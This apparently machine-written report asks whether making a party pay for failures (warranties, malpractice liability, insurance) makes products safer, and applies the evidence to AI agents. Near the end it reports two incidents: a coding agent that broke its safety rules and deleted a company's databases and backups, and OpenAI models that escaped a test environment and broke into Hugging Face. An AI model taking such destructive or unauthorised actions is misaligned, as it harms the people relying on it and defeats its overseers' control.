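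The estimate of θ is −1,674. For an engine with an hourly contract, the correction therefore lowers expected reliability by about 330 hours if the engine's chance of having that contract was 90%, and by about 2,340 hours if it was 20%. The correction raises the estimated benefit of an hourly contract from 30 hours to 2,525 (95% confidence interval: 882 to 4,168). After testing other versions of the model, Guajardo and colleagues conclude that hourly contracts make engines 25% to 40% more reliable.

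The whole effect depends on the correction, which is a reason for caution. Ideally, the first stage would include something that influences the choice of contract but does not itself affect reliability. Here, every characteristic in the first stage also appears in the second, so the correction relies on the assumption that the hidden factors follow a particular statistical distribution. Some observable evidence supports the correction. Customers with large fleets were more likely to choose hourly contracts, and their engines were less reliable, other things being equal. The results were similar in a different type of model that included all 763 engines with a removal of any kind. Among the 56 engines with more than one unplanned removal, the effect was about as large but not statistically significant.

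Even if the estimate is right, the effect might not be the same size for AI. Under a time-and-materials contract, Rolls-Royce can profit from a failure because it sells the customer expensive parts. An AI developer whose users get refunds from a card network usually earns nothing from a failure and still loses a few customers. Making the developer pay those refunds would change its incentives in the same direction as an hourly contract, but probably by less.

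Guajardo and colleagues could explain only part of the improvement. Engines with hourly contracts had more planned removals, averaging 0.56 each over the five years, compared with 0.35 for the other engines. Without planned maintenance in the equation, the estimated effect of the contract rises to 2,968 hours, so about 440 hours may come from the extra removals. The rest could come from more thorough inspections, earlier replacement of parts or redesign, but the engine data cannot show how much came from each. For an AI agent, a more thorough inspection would be like a better check before payment, and redesign would be like fixing the root cause of failures.

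The study could also miss some of the benefits of redesign. If hourly contracts led Rolls-Royce to develop a better part, the company could fit it to engines under both types of contract, and the comparison would show no difference. A study of AI users would have the same problem if refunds led a developer to retrain its model, because users without cover would get the better model too.

### Long warranties on unreliable cars

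Car warranties are public, so researchers can compare their length with the reliability of the cars. In the United States, more reliable cars often have not had longer warranties, although they should if warranties signal quality. Douglas, Glennon and Lane (1993), in *Warranty, quality and price in the US automobile market*, tried to explain why better cars tended to have worse warranties. *Warranty Length, Product Reliability, and Secondary Markets* found that the most and least reliable makers offered longer warranties than those in between. It suggests that makers of unreliable cars can afford long warranties if they also buy back used cars, which reduces their warranty costs and keeps the used cars from competing with new ones.

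A newer brand may also need a long warranty because buyers don't yet trust it. Lázár (2014), in *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties*, reviews a study by Choi and Ishii that compared Hyundai with Honda and Lexus with BMW. In each pair, the newer brand covered the engine and transmission for two years longer. Choi and Ishii found that buyers treated a longer warranty as a sign of quality, and that this influenced them more than their wish to avoid risk. *Service Competition and Product Quality in the U.S. Automobile Industry* estimates that the median buyer would pay about $850 for a year of warranty, or 3.1% of the median car's price. A company can therefore gain from a long warranty even if its cars are no better than its rivals'.

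Retailers can also weaken the signal. *Crossed signals*, a study of ten years of appliance and electronics sales, indicates that independent retailers tend to promote brands with shorter warranties because this helps them sell extended service contracts.

Comparing warranties and quality at one point in time cannot show whether warranties make companies work harder. Reliable companies have lower claim costs, and less trusted brands have more need to reassure buyers, so either could offer longer cover without any change in effort. Lázár describes a better test by Chu and Chintagunta (2011), who examined whether longer warranties in the past were followed by higher quality. They found no significant evidence of this for computer servers or cars. Their results instead supported the insurance explanation and the idea that companies offer a range of warranties to charge cautious customers more.

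This is weak evidence against the incentive explanation, because server manufacturers offered similar warranties and changed them little as their products improved, leaving researchers little variation to study. A more convincing test would track products before and after a new law made their manufacturers pay for more failures, and compare them with products the law did not cover. It would also have to count failures outside the warranty, because a company that extends its warranty from one year to three will receive more claims even if its product fails as often as before.

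### Finding a defect in the claims

Warranty claims can also help a company improve its product by showing engineers what goes wrong. Wehrt distinguishes design flaws, which are present in every unit, from manufacturing flaws, which affect only some. If claims come from units made in every month and factory, the design is probably at fault. If they come mostly from units made in a single week, engineers can look for a bad batch of parts or a mistake on the production line.

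The pattern of use can also help explain why a product fails. *Determination of Optimum Warranty Region for Two Dimensional Dependent Data* (2025) calls warranty analysis essential to improving manufactured products, and mentions a 1995 study that modelled car claims by both age and mileage. A rubber seal that hardens over time will tend to fail at a similar age in every car, while a bearing that wears out will tend to fail at a similar mileage. But if a warranty ends after three years or 36,000 miles, whichever comes first, the cars with the heaviest use leave the records earliest, which creates a gap in the data.

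An AI developer could sort refund claims by model version and type of task. A sudden rise in claims after an update would suggest the update caused the problem, while the same error in several versions would point to something they share. The developer could then test a fix on the instructions that had led to claims. It can do this only if it receives the claims, and it may not if a card network handles the refunds.

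Goodwill repairs are free repairs that a manufacturer or dealer provides after the warranty has expired, usually to keep a customer happy. They can hide a defect if the dealer records the repair as a customer-service expense and does not report the faulty part, because the engineers may then conclude that the part lasts well beyond the warranty period. An AI company could similarly fail to learn from its agent's mistakes if it gives annoyed users free credits without recording what the agent did wrong.

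Even when a company knows what is wrong with its product, it can often save money more easily by reducing warranty coverage than by fixing the product. Arnum (2003), in *Dell Cuts Warranty Cost, Raises Warranty Revenue*, reports that Dell shortened the warranty on its consumer computers from three years to one to save money. Customers then paid extra to extend it, which also raised Dell's revenue. Dell could do this without making the computers more reliable. An AI developer that could change its refund terms at will would have the same option.

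A supplier with a performance contract cannot avoid the cost so easily, and some suppliers have changed their products under these contracts. Guajardo and colleagues cite one programme that produced 90 improvements to an auxiliary power unit, 20 of them for reliability, and a US Navy engine under a Rolls-Royce contract whose average time between removals rose from 700 hours to more than 900. These are industry reports without comparison groups, so the equipment might have improved anyway. In a 2008 survey of people in the aerospace industry, 33% said they had evidence of better performance or lower costs under such contracts, 36% said they did not and 31% said it was too early to tell.

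### Security companies that promise to pay for breaches

Warranties for security software are a closer but less encouraging comparison to AI. In 2014, Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of WhiteHat Security, promised that if hackers broke into a customer's systems, his company would refund its fees and pay the first $250,000 of the customer's costs. He argued that such guarantees would end "snake oil", meaning security products that don't work. In *Lemons and Liability*, Woods (2023) counts 14 companies that had announced these cyber warranties by 2023, with limits of up to $5 million.

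The terms are much narrower than the headline amounts suggest. Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties* (2020), examined 15 warranties and found that ten covered only the repair or replacement of a defective security product. The other five covered some consequences of an attack, such as the cost of investigating it and notifying customers, but none covered regulatory fines or claims from third parties.

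Some exclusions reflected the limits of the product. A company that checked source code for weaknesses would not pay if hackers exploited one that nobody knew about at the time. Other exclusions are harder to defend. One monitoring company covered only attacks by advanced persistent threats, the skilled groups that spend months inside a target's systems. Woods and Moore found this strange, because other attacks are presumably easier to detect. A backup company excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen login details, although attackers often get in this way.

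There is little evidence that these warranties pay out often. Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had paid no claims in the four years since it announced its warranty. The warranty's narrow terms probably explain at least part of this record, though the product may also have worked extremely well. Coalition also says that 6.6% of large businesses made a cyber insurance claim in 2023. At that rate, 100 large businesses would make about 26 claims in four years, many of them for email fraud or other losses outside CrowdStrike's warranty.

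Coalition concludes that these warranties are largely marketing. It employs Woods and sells cyber insurance, which competes with the warranties, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the rest of its evidence is hard to dismiss. Four of the six warranties announced before 2020 seem to have disappeared, some after the vendor changed owners. Woods says that a vendor has little reason to continue a warranty after "a quick splash in the press".

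In the pressure model, a warranty that almost never pays out has a covered fraction c close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the vendor's loss from a failure. Even when a warranty pays out, an insurer may bear the cost instead of the vendor. Some vendors insured their warranties, as some AI companies now do with performance warranties.

Cyber warranties may still indicate quality. Woods compared 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers and other devices. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, compared with 4.46 for the others. Woods reports a statistically significant difference, but the test treats thousands of ratings of the same few products as independent evidence. Customers also find it hard to judge how well a security product stops attacks, and their ratings partly reflect things like customer service. The result is consistent with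 the idea that better vendors are more willing to offer warranties, but it doesn't show that offering one led any vendor to improve its product.

The warranties give customers reasons to take more care. Rubrik, which sells backup services, requires monthly "health checks" and secure settings for encryption and user access. Another vendor insists on controlling the product's security settings itself. These conditions could prevent attacks, but they also give vendors more grounds to refuse a claim. Coalition doubts that most small businesses could meet them.

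It can also be hard to establish which product failed. An attack may exploit several programs in turn, and Woods says that investigators are inconsistent about naming a single cause. The legal system also gives companies reasons to obscure the cause. Vendors avoid this problem by listing exactly which events they will pay for. An AI developer could do the same with errors that are easy to verify from a log, such as the wrong date or a price above the user's limit.

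Woods and Moore think cyber warranties help mainly by stopping vendors from exaggerating what their products can do. A customer who reads the exclusions learns which attacks the vendor doesn't expect to stop. If an AI developer promised to pay for wrong dates but not for poor hotel choices, users would at least know which decisions to check themselves.

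## Medical malpractice law and no-fault compensation

When a careless doctor injures a patient in the United States, an insurer normally pays the compensation and the doctor's premium usually stays the same. This closely resembles a card network refunding users for an AI developer's mistakes, whereas a company that honours a warranty pays for the failures of its own product. Many US states have also changed how much injured patients can recover in damages, so researchers can check whether care got worse when liability fell.

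### How much of a payment reaches the doctor

*Big Data and Deterrence* (Engstrom, 2015) reports that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims brings no payment. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 patients injured by negligence would get money. Most states require doctors to carry insurance, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on that doctor's own claims. In the pressure model, the covered fraction c is therefore under 2%, and the doctor's pass-through share s is close to zero.

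A lawsuit hurts even an insured doctor, who loses time and perhaps some reputation whether or not it ends in a payment. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, report that 31% of American doctors have ever faced a malpractice suit, and that over 70% of these suits end without a payment. But Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, argue that these losses improve care only if doctors believe that good care keeps them out of court. Most negligently injured patients never sue, some patients sue doctors who did nothing wrong, and doctors learn about the law largely from rumours and anecdotes.

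Such a small chance of having to pay may have little influence on anyone. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, cite crime research suggesting that punishment deters only once its probability reaches 25% to 40%, depending on the offence. They also describe a laboratory game in which students could claim damages from players who harmed them. Damages equal to the harm did not stop cooperation from breaking down over time. Cooperation held up better only when claims were very likely to succeed or when damages were tripled. A refund scheme for AI agents could pay out far more reliably than malpractice law does, but only if users notice errors and file claims.

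Hospitals have more at stake than individual doctors. Some fund their own claims or own the company that insures them, so each extra claim costs them money. But a hospital may also earn money by treating harm that it caused. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman 2022) lists what Medi-Cal, California's public health insurer for people on low incomes, paid for patients with diagnoses that suggest preventable harm, such as pressure ulcers. These payments came to nearly $791 million in 2018 under the part of the programme that pays for each service separately. Much of that money probably went on care the patients needed anyway, and some of the harm may have happened elsewhere. Still, a hospital that bills for treating a pressure ulcer it caused is in much the same position as Rolls-Royce when it sells parts for an engine that has failed.

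### States that capped damages

Courts can award an injured patient money for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and for noneconomic losses, such as pain. Many states have capped awards for noneconomic losses. A cap makes successful claims cheaper but doesn't directly change how a hospital works, so a rise in injuries after a cap would suggest that liability had been preventing some injuries.

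*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compares changes in patient safety in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with changes in 26 states that did not adopt caps in those years. It uses data from 1999 to 2010 on 22 patient safety indicators, which a US government agency designed to identify preventable harm from hospital records.

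Harm increased after the caps, though the estimated increase differs between versions of the paper. Engstrom quotes 10% to 15% from an early draft. Needleman quotes 16% from a 2020 draft, along with a 31% fall in malpractice payouts per doctor. In the published version, Zabinski and Black conclude that certain non-fatal events became more common. They found that safety declined gradually, with no clear rise in deaths.

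Extracts from Zabinski and Black's work in the trade publication Relias Media show that safety also declined broadly, both for mistakes that often lead to lawsuits, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery, and for harm that rarely does, such as bloodstream infections from a tube in a large vein. Doctors who were thinking only about lawsuits would have become less careful mainly about leaving objects in patients. The pattern fits better with hospitals paying less attention to safety in general, which is plausible because hospitals bear more of the cost of claims than doctors do. Zabinski and Black accept that an unrelated change in the five states could also explain it.

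The increase could partly reflect a change in who was in hospital. Doctors who fear lawsuits may admit patients who don't need a bed, and admit fewer of them after a cap. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and harms 20 of them. If it stops admitting 100 healthy patients who would not have been harmed, the rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, an increase of about 11%, although it still harms 20 people. Staff might also record complications more openly once they worry less about lawsuits, which would also raise the measured rate.

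Over a longer period, Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found almost no effect from caps. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and surveys about cancer screening from 1987 to 2008. Their basic equation was

Qₛₜ = βCₛₜ + γₛ + λₜ + other factors + εₛₜ

Qₛₜ measures the quality of care in state s and year t, Cₛₜ is one if the state has a cap that year and zero otherwise, and β is the effect of a cap on quality. The term γₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, λₜ accounts for changes that affect every state in the same year, and εₛₜ is the unexplained variation.

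| Measure (higher means worse care) | Estimated change after a cap | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | +4.9% |
| Avoidable admissions that leave doctors little discretion | −0.5% | +4.3% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% |

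None of these changes is statistically significant. The estimated changes in screening were also close to zero, and their confidence intervals rule out a fall of more than 4% in any of the six tests. The screening result is informative because missed cancers often lead to lawsuits, so doctors had less reason to screen once lawsuits became cheaper.

These results conflict with Zabinski and Black's less than they seem to. Frakes and Jena left out surgical complications, which are a large part of what patient safety indicators measure, because caps might change how many operations surgeons perform. The two studies overlap mainly on childbirth, where Zabinski and Black found that injuries to mothers rose by 7% in one category of vaginal birth. That is slightly above the top of Frakes and Jena's confidence interval for all births. Frakes and Jena also had few injuries to study. Their data covered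 about 600 deliveries per state each year, and nearly 4% of them, or about 24, injured the mother.

### Soldiers who cannot sue

A cap on damages reduces liability but doesn't remove it. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a setting where some patients cannot sue at all. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, though their families can, and everyone can sue over care at a civilian hospital. When the military closed a base hospital, many patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber used these closures to estimate the effect of immunity from lawsuits.

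There is suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients on outcomes including deaths within a year, readmissions and birth injuries. If the threat of lawsuits were preventing many serious mistakes, removing it altogether should have made care noticeably worse.

The design could still miss some of the benefits of liability. A military hospital that treats both soldiers and their families has to worry about lawsuits from the families. If it improves its infection control for that reason, it protects the soldiers too, and a comparison between the two groups won't detect the improvement. Doctors may also treat every patient the same way out of habit, although the fall in spending suggests that they treated soldiers somewhat differently.

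### Why most studies find no effect

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, JAMA, 2020) reviewed 37 American studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

| Outcome | Studies | No link between more liability and better care | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care in pregnancy and childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
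| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as complications and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The last column makes the evidence for liability look stronger than it is. One of the seven obstetric studies found a significant benefit in only 2 of the 23 models it tested, and chance alone would produce about one significant result among 23. Some of the positive results are also hard to believe. In one study, a doubling of a county's malpractice awards per head was associated with a 2% fall in deaths from all causes. Mello and colleagues call that effect surprisingly large because medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths.

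Zabinski and Black's result was the outlier. In 62 of 93 models of non-fatal harm outside obstetrics, they found evidence that liability improves safety. In the version that Mello and colleagues reviewed, caps on damages raised the rate of any recorded safety event by 0.16 percentage points, or about one additional patient in every 625. Mello and colleagues saw no obvious weakness in the study apart from its narrow focus on caps.

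Many of the other studies may have missed a real effect. Sage and Underhill point out that 21 of the 37 measured liability by the number of claims, the cost of claims or the price of insurance. Bad care leads to more claims, so an area with careless surgeons will have both more lawsuits and more injured patients, which could hide any benefit of liability. Studies of changes in the law, such as new caps, are less vulnerable to this problem, but doctors often don't know the law has changed and so may not react to it.

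Counting significant results also treats an imprecise study as if it had found no effect. Needleman makes this criticism, and also says that all but one of the studies of legal reforms gave estimates consistent with worse care after liability fell. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the studies' results. Frakes and Jena's main estimates for childbirth are in the opposite direction, and Mello and colleagues list several reforms that reduced liability and were followed by better outcomes.

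Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps do not generally harm patients. A hospital association funded their work. Their review includes Zabinski and Black's study and another that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. Needleman, who favours raising or removing California's cap, calls Zabinski and Black's study the best available. Michael Frakes co-wrote the JAMA review and both studies described above that found little or no effect, so those works are not entirely independent either. Overall, the evidence suggests that caps have little effect on deaths and may cause a modest rise in less serious harm in hospitals, though the case for that rise depends heavily on data from five states.

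The pressure model predicts weak effects here, because a cap mainly reduces a bill the doctor was not paying. Caps may not even change the doctor's premium much. Earlier studies in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review found that caps lowered premiums, but two later ones found no effect. Donohue and Ho's *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims* also found no evidence that caps adopted between 1991 and 2004 changed the number of claims. The malpractice studies therefore provide little evidence of how a developer would behave if it paid its own refunds. They are more relevant to schemes in which a third party pays and charges the developer a flat price, and they give little reason to expect such payments to make the product safer.

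### Changing the standard or the person who pays

Frakes and Jena offer another reason caps make little difference. American courts have mostly judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do. If every doctor in an area skips a useful test, skipping it isn't negligent, so even unlimited damages give them no reason to order it.

Some states used to judge doctors in malpractice cases against others nearby and later switched to a national standard. Frakes and Jena found that quality improved substantially where the new standard demanded better care than local doctors had been giving, and did not fall where it allowed worse care. In the 2016 version, they say more cautiously that quality "may improve" after such a change. States with poor care could have been catching up for other reasons, and Courtemanche and Garuccio suggest that tighter supply in those areas before the reform may be part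 of the explanation.

If the same is true of AI, the definition of a failure matters as well as how much the developer pays for one. A rule that held AI agents only to the usual standard would put no pressure on developers to fix an error that every agent makes. American Express compares each purchase with what the customer confirmed, so a wrong date counts as an error however common it is.

Several states have also limited joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient injured by two parties collect the whole award from either of them. Under that rule, a rich hospital may end up paying for a mistake that was mostly the doctor's. With the limits, some or all defendants pay only in proportion to their own fault.

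Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings that care in pregnancy and childbirth improved after such reforms, three findings of no effect and none of harm. Mello and colleagues treat improvements of this kind as evidence against deterrence, because the reforms reduce defendants' liability. But the reforms may also bring each party's payments closer to the harm it caused, in which case the improvements support the idea that liability deters harm better when the party at fault pays. However, Mello and colleagues also report a study that found higher mortality among white infants after these reforms in one of its two models. Insurance would also shield doctors from part of the change in liability.

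### Drivers and company directors

All of these rules make the victim prove that someone was at fault. A no-fault scheme drops this requirement. Under no-fault car insurance, people injured in a crash can claim at least part of their losses directly from an insurer, and the driver who caused the crash is no longer liable for that part. If liability makes people drive carefully, traffic deaths should rise when a state adopts such a scheme.

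Van Rooij and Brownlee summarise two reviews that together cover 11 studies. Six, including one by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), found increases in fatal accidents of 2% to 15%. The other five found no effect. One of these, by Paul Heaton and Eric Helland, examined the widest range of accidents. Engstrom adds that some researchers found a marked rise in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which adopted pure no-fault laws, while others using data from US states found none.

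The reviewers fairly called this evidence mixed, but it leans toward no-fault laws increasing deaths. If no-fault insurance had no effect on driving, chance should have produced some studies with fewer deaths and some with more, but no study in the reviews supports the idea that no-fault laws save lives. However, the studies share much of the same data, and journals may be more willing to publish a striking result than a null one.

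Even a small increase would be notable, because drivers have strong reasons to avoid a crash whoever pays, including the risk of dying in it. By contrast, a developer loses nothing directly when its agent books the wrong flight. No-fault schemes do help American claimants, who recover a larger share of their economic losses and get the money sooner, although premiums are higher.

The clearest evidence of moral hazard in Van Rooij and Brownlee's survey concerns liability insurance for company directors. Shareholders can sue directors and senior managers for decisions that damage the company, and many companies buy insurance against such lawsuits. Seven studies found significant signs that managers with this cover take more risks or behave worse. Insured companies were more likely to overpay for other firms in one study, and more often had to correct their published earnings in several others.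 Managers who already planned to take risks may have bought more insurance, so the cover may not have caused all of this behaviour.

Insurers could in principle have kept up the pressure on managers to be careful. They charged riskier companies more, but it is unclear whether the higher premiums made managers more careful, and interviews with people in the industry indicated that insurers did not monitor their clients' behavior. Managers at an AI company also decide how much risk to take, and they can calculate the cost of a claim better than a doctor can in the middle of an operation. Charging a riskier developer higher premiums may therefore not be enough to make it find and fix the root causes of failures.

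### Hospitals that pay and investigate

A doctor who wants to avoid mistakes may not be able to remove their causes. Sage and Underhill say that decades of research have traced medical errors more to how hospitals organise care than to individual inattention. They agree with Mello and colleagues that the law should hold the hospital mainly responsible for malpractice on its premises, an arrangement called enterprise liability. The hospital can change its procedures, staffing and equipment, and most American doctors now work for hospitals or large medical groups.

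Some hospitals also run communication-and-resolution programmes. After an injury, the hospital talks openly with the patient, may offer compensation, and uses what it learns to make care safer. This links compensation to prevention, because the organisation that hears the complaint and bears the cost can also investigate the cause and change the procedure.

Sage and Underhill base their support for these programmes on how they should work rather than on a measured fall in injuries. A fall in lawsuits wouldn't show that injuries had fallen, because patients who receive an apology and a prompt offer may decide not to sue even if the hospital keeps making the same mistakes.

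### Defensive medicine and hidden errors

Fear of liability can also change behaviour without making anyone safer. Doctors practise defensive medicine when they choose treatment to protect themselves from a lawsuit rather than to help the patient. They may order unnecessary tests, or avoid risky operations that some patients need. In Sage and Underhill's breast cancer example, a gynaecologist refers a patient to a radiologist for a mammogram, the radiologist refers her to a surgeon for a biopsy, and the surgeon sends her back to the gynaecologist. Each referral gives the referring doctor some protection but may delay the patient's diagnosis.

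The study of military patients is good evidence that some care is defensive, since spending fell without measurable harm when patients could not sue. Evidence from damage caps is less consistent. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black) found that use of the main imaging tests rose after states adopted caps in the 2000s, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Heart procedures did not increase and probably fell. For childbirth, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that intensive procedures became less common after legal reforms, ten that they became more common, and 30 of no effect.

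Doctors' fear of liability may depend more on reputation and hearsay than on the law itself. Van Rooij and Brownlee mention a study in which doctors in Texas feared liability much more than doctors in Denmark and practised much more defensively, but knew far less about their own law.

A lawsuit may change how doctors treat patients in ways that have little to do with errors. Mello and colleagues describe a study of emergency doctors whose patient-experience scores rose by about 6.5 percentile points after someone filed a claim against them. The doctors may have started giving better care, but they may also have become more pleasant because they thought patients who like their doctor are less likely to sue.

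An AI developer that had to pay for errors could become defensive too, for example by making the agent refuse difficult tasks or ask the user to approve every step of a purchase.

Liability can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Engstrom reports that many experts believe malpractice law leads doctors to hide errors, which could make patients less safe. Sage and Underhill say that many doctors see a claim as almost a criminal accusation, and that this makes them less open. Neither source estimates how many errors doctors hide. But lawsuits can also reveal facts, because each side has to disclose evidence about how the injury happened.

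A developer has more control over the evidence than a doctor does, because it usually decides what its agent records. If the developer pays for every error it can identify, it has a reason to keep less detailed logs. If a third party paid the refunds, the developer would have less reason to limit its logs, but it would also save less money by fixing errors.

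## The record where AI companies and their insurers pay

AI developers already pay for one kind of failure themselves, copyright infringement, and a few carmakers pay for damage their driving software causes. Insurers cover some other failures. The record is only a few years old, and much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. It consists mostly of promises and incidents, which show who pays and who finds out what went wrong, but not what any developer would have done without the compensation scheme.

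### Copyright claims and everything else

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect business customers against intellectual-property claims, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. If a publisher sues one of these customers because a model's output copied a protected work, the developer covers the cost of the claim.

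These promises can carry conditions. Microsoft's, introduced in September 2023, required customers to use the guardrails and content filters built into its products. Without that condition, a customer could switch off an annoying filter and Microsoft would still pay for any resulting claims. But a filter only blocks copied text after the model generates it, so it doesn't make the model less likely to generate that text.

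Developers had a commercial reason to offer this cover. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), the insurance founder Rune Kvist recalls that intellectual-property risks made customers wary of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Customers cannot inspect the training data the developer chose, so under Priest's theory of warranties, the developer should bear losses from those risks.

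There seem to be no public figures on whether models copy less because of the indemnities. Even if copying fell, it would be hard to tell whether the indemnities were the cause, because copyright owners also sue developers directly. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion of its own money to settle a case about books it had collected for training, which involved no customer indemnity. A developer that faces bills of that size already has a strong reason to watch what it trains on.

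For most other failures, customers bear the loss under their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. The copyright promises do not cover defamation, fraud, injuries or harm from an agent's own actions. A hypothetical business that pays $30,000 a year and loses $600,000 through an agent's mistake could recover at most $30,000, a pass-through share of 5%, and would have to prove that the developer was liable. Large companies accept these terms too, because only a handful of developers sell the most capable models.

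The cap still applies when a business is insured. An insurer that pays a business normally takes over the business's rights against whoever caused the loss, and here those rights are limited to $30,000, the same amount the business could have claimed without insurance. Insurance therefore raises the developer's payments only if the insurer pursues claims that the business would have dropped.

### Carmakers that pay for their software's mistakes

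In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from accidents that happen while its God's Eye driving system is parking the car. The pledge applies in China, and owners contact BYD's after-sales staff instead of claiming on their insurance, according to The Standard's *BYD makes safety pledge for cars with proprietary assisted driving in China*. *BYD Brings L4 Autonomous Parking with Full Liability Guarantee* (2025) says BYD pays for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries if a malfunction or software error caused the accident and a legal proceeding finds the car at fault. Owners also avoid the higher premium that often follows an insurance claim.

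BYD is the closest existing case to a developer that pays its own refunds. It wrote the software, bears the whole loss, hears about each accident from the owner, and can send a fix to every car.

BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, said at a launch event that use of the parking feature had risen to 93% after the pledge and that the feature's accident rate was almost zero, according to 智通财经's *智驾权责难题迎新解法* (2026). *比亚迪全球首创智驾双兜底 真敢赔!*, by the Chinese motoring account 汽车显微镜 (2026), puts use before the pledge at 21%. It describes a cycle in which cover leads to more use, which produces more data, which makes the software safer.

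The figures do not establish that cycle. Both articles are promotional, and neither gives the accident rate before the pledge, which may also have been almost zero. BYD was about to update the software, so the feature could have improved for reasons unrelated to the pledge. The drivers also changed. Suppose early users mainly used the feature for awkward spaces, and it scraped something in 5 of 1,000 attempts. If new users then added 3,000 easy attempts with one scrape, the rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.15% without any improvement in the software.

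The rise in use is more believable, because people plausibly avoided a feature that could leave them with a repair bill. The increase, from 21% to 93%, is more than fourfold, about the growth needed to offset third-party cover in the earlier worked example. But "use" here could mean the share of owners who have tried the feature once, which would be a poor measure of how often they park with it.

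In May 2026, BYD (2026) extended the pledge in China to a feature that assists drivers on city streets. Daily use rose by half within three days, according to 汽车显微镜. The city pledge lasts one year, while the parking pledge lasts for the life of the car. City crashes can be far more expensive than scrapes in a car park, and a one-year term lets BYD see the claims before it commits itself further. If the claims are high, it can improve the software or let the pledge lapse.

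Other Chinese drivers can buy smart-driving insurance, usually with a limit on payments. 智通财经 argues that this lets carmakers pass the risk of their technology to customers and insurers, who lack the data to judge what the software did. The article plainly favors BYD, but the contrast is fair. An insurer that cannot read the driving record will struggle to tell whether the driver or the software was at fault, while BYD can tell and then change the software.

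Claims under BYD's arrangement go straight to the manufacturer and don't appear in drivers' insurance records, so outsiders have little data to check BYD's figures against. Mercedes-Benz had earlier said it would accept responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot, its system for motorway traffic, caused while driving. It does not seem to have released claims data that would show whether the promise made any difference.

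### When nobody has promised to pay

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of a software company called PocketOS in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Salangsang (2026) uses the case to show why a cyber policy might not cover such a loss. These policies usually assume that an intruder got in, but this case involved no attacker. The agent was using an access token, a digital key to the company's systems, that carried too many permissions.

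Several parties could have prevented the loss. The agent broke its safety rules, which was its developer's responsibility. Limiting the token's permissions or keeping backups out of the agent's reach would have reduced the damage. The developer would have had good grounds to dispute a bill for the whole loss.

The founder told the story publicly, and it spread widely among security managers. A prompt insurance payment might have made the founder less inclined to publicise the deletion, but the deletion could also have been too dramatic to keep quiet. There is no way to tell from one case. Salangsang reports no change in how often coding agents delete things as a result of the publicity.

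The victim of an AI failure may not be a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a complete log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. The log could matter more for prevention than the computing, since it would show how the agents got in.

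### General insurers back away

Many businesses have had insurance against AI failures without asking for it, because older liability policies did not mention AI and so covered AI losses by default. Insurers call this silent cover. It makes up most of their exposure to AI agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers and insurance professionals. The insurer has not priced the risk, so a business pays the same premium whether it uses a careful agent or a reckless one. Silent cover is therefore close to the flat-priced third party in the pressure model.

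Insurers are now withdrawing some of their cover for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that the form defines the technology broadly enough to cause disputes. If an engineer used a chatbot while designing a ladder that later collapsed, the insurer and the manufacturer could argue for years over whether the injury arose out of AI.

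The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for claims involving any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation could be enough to remove cover. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests they received, according to CSIS. These numbers somewhat overstate how far insurers have pulled back, because insurers don't have to use the exclusions they get approved. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

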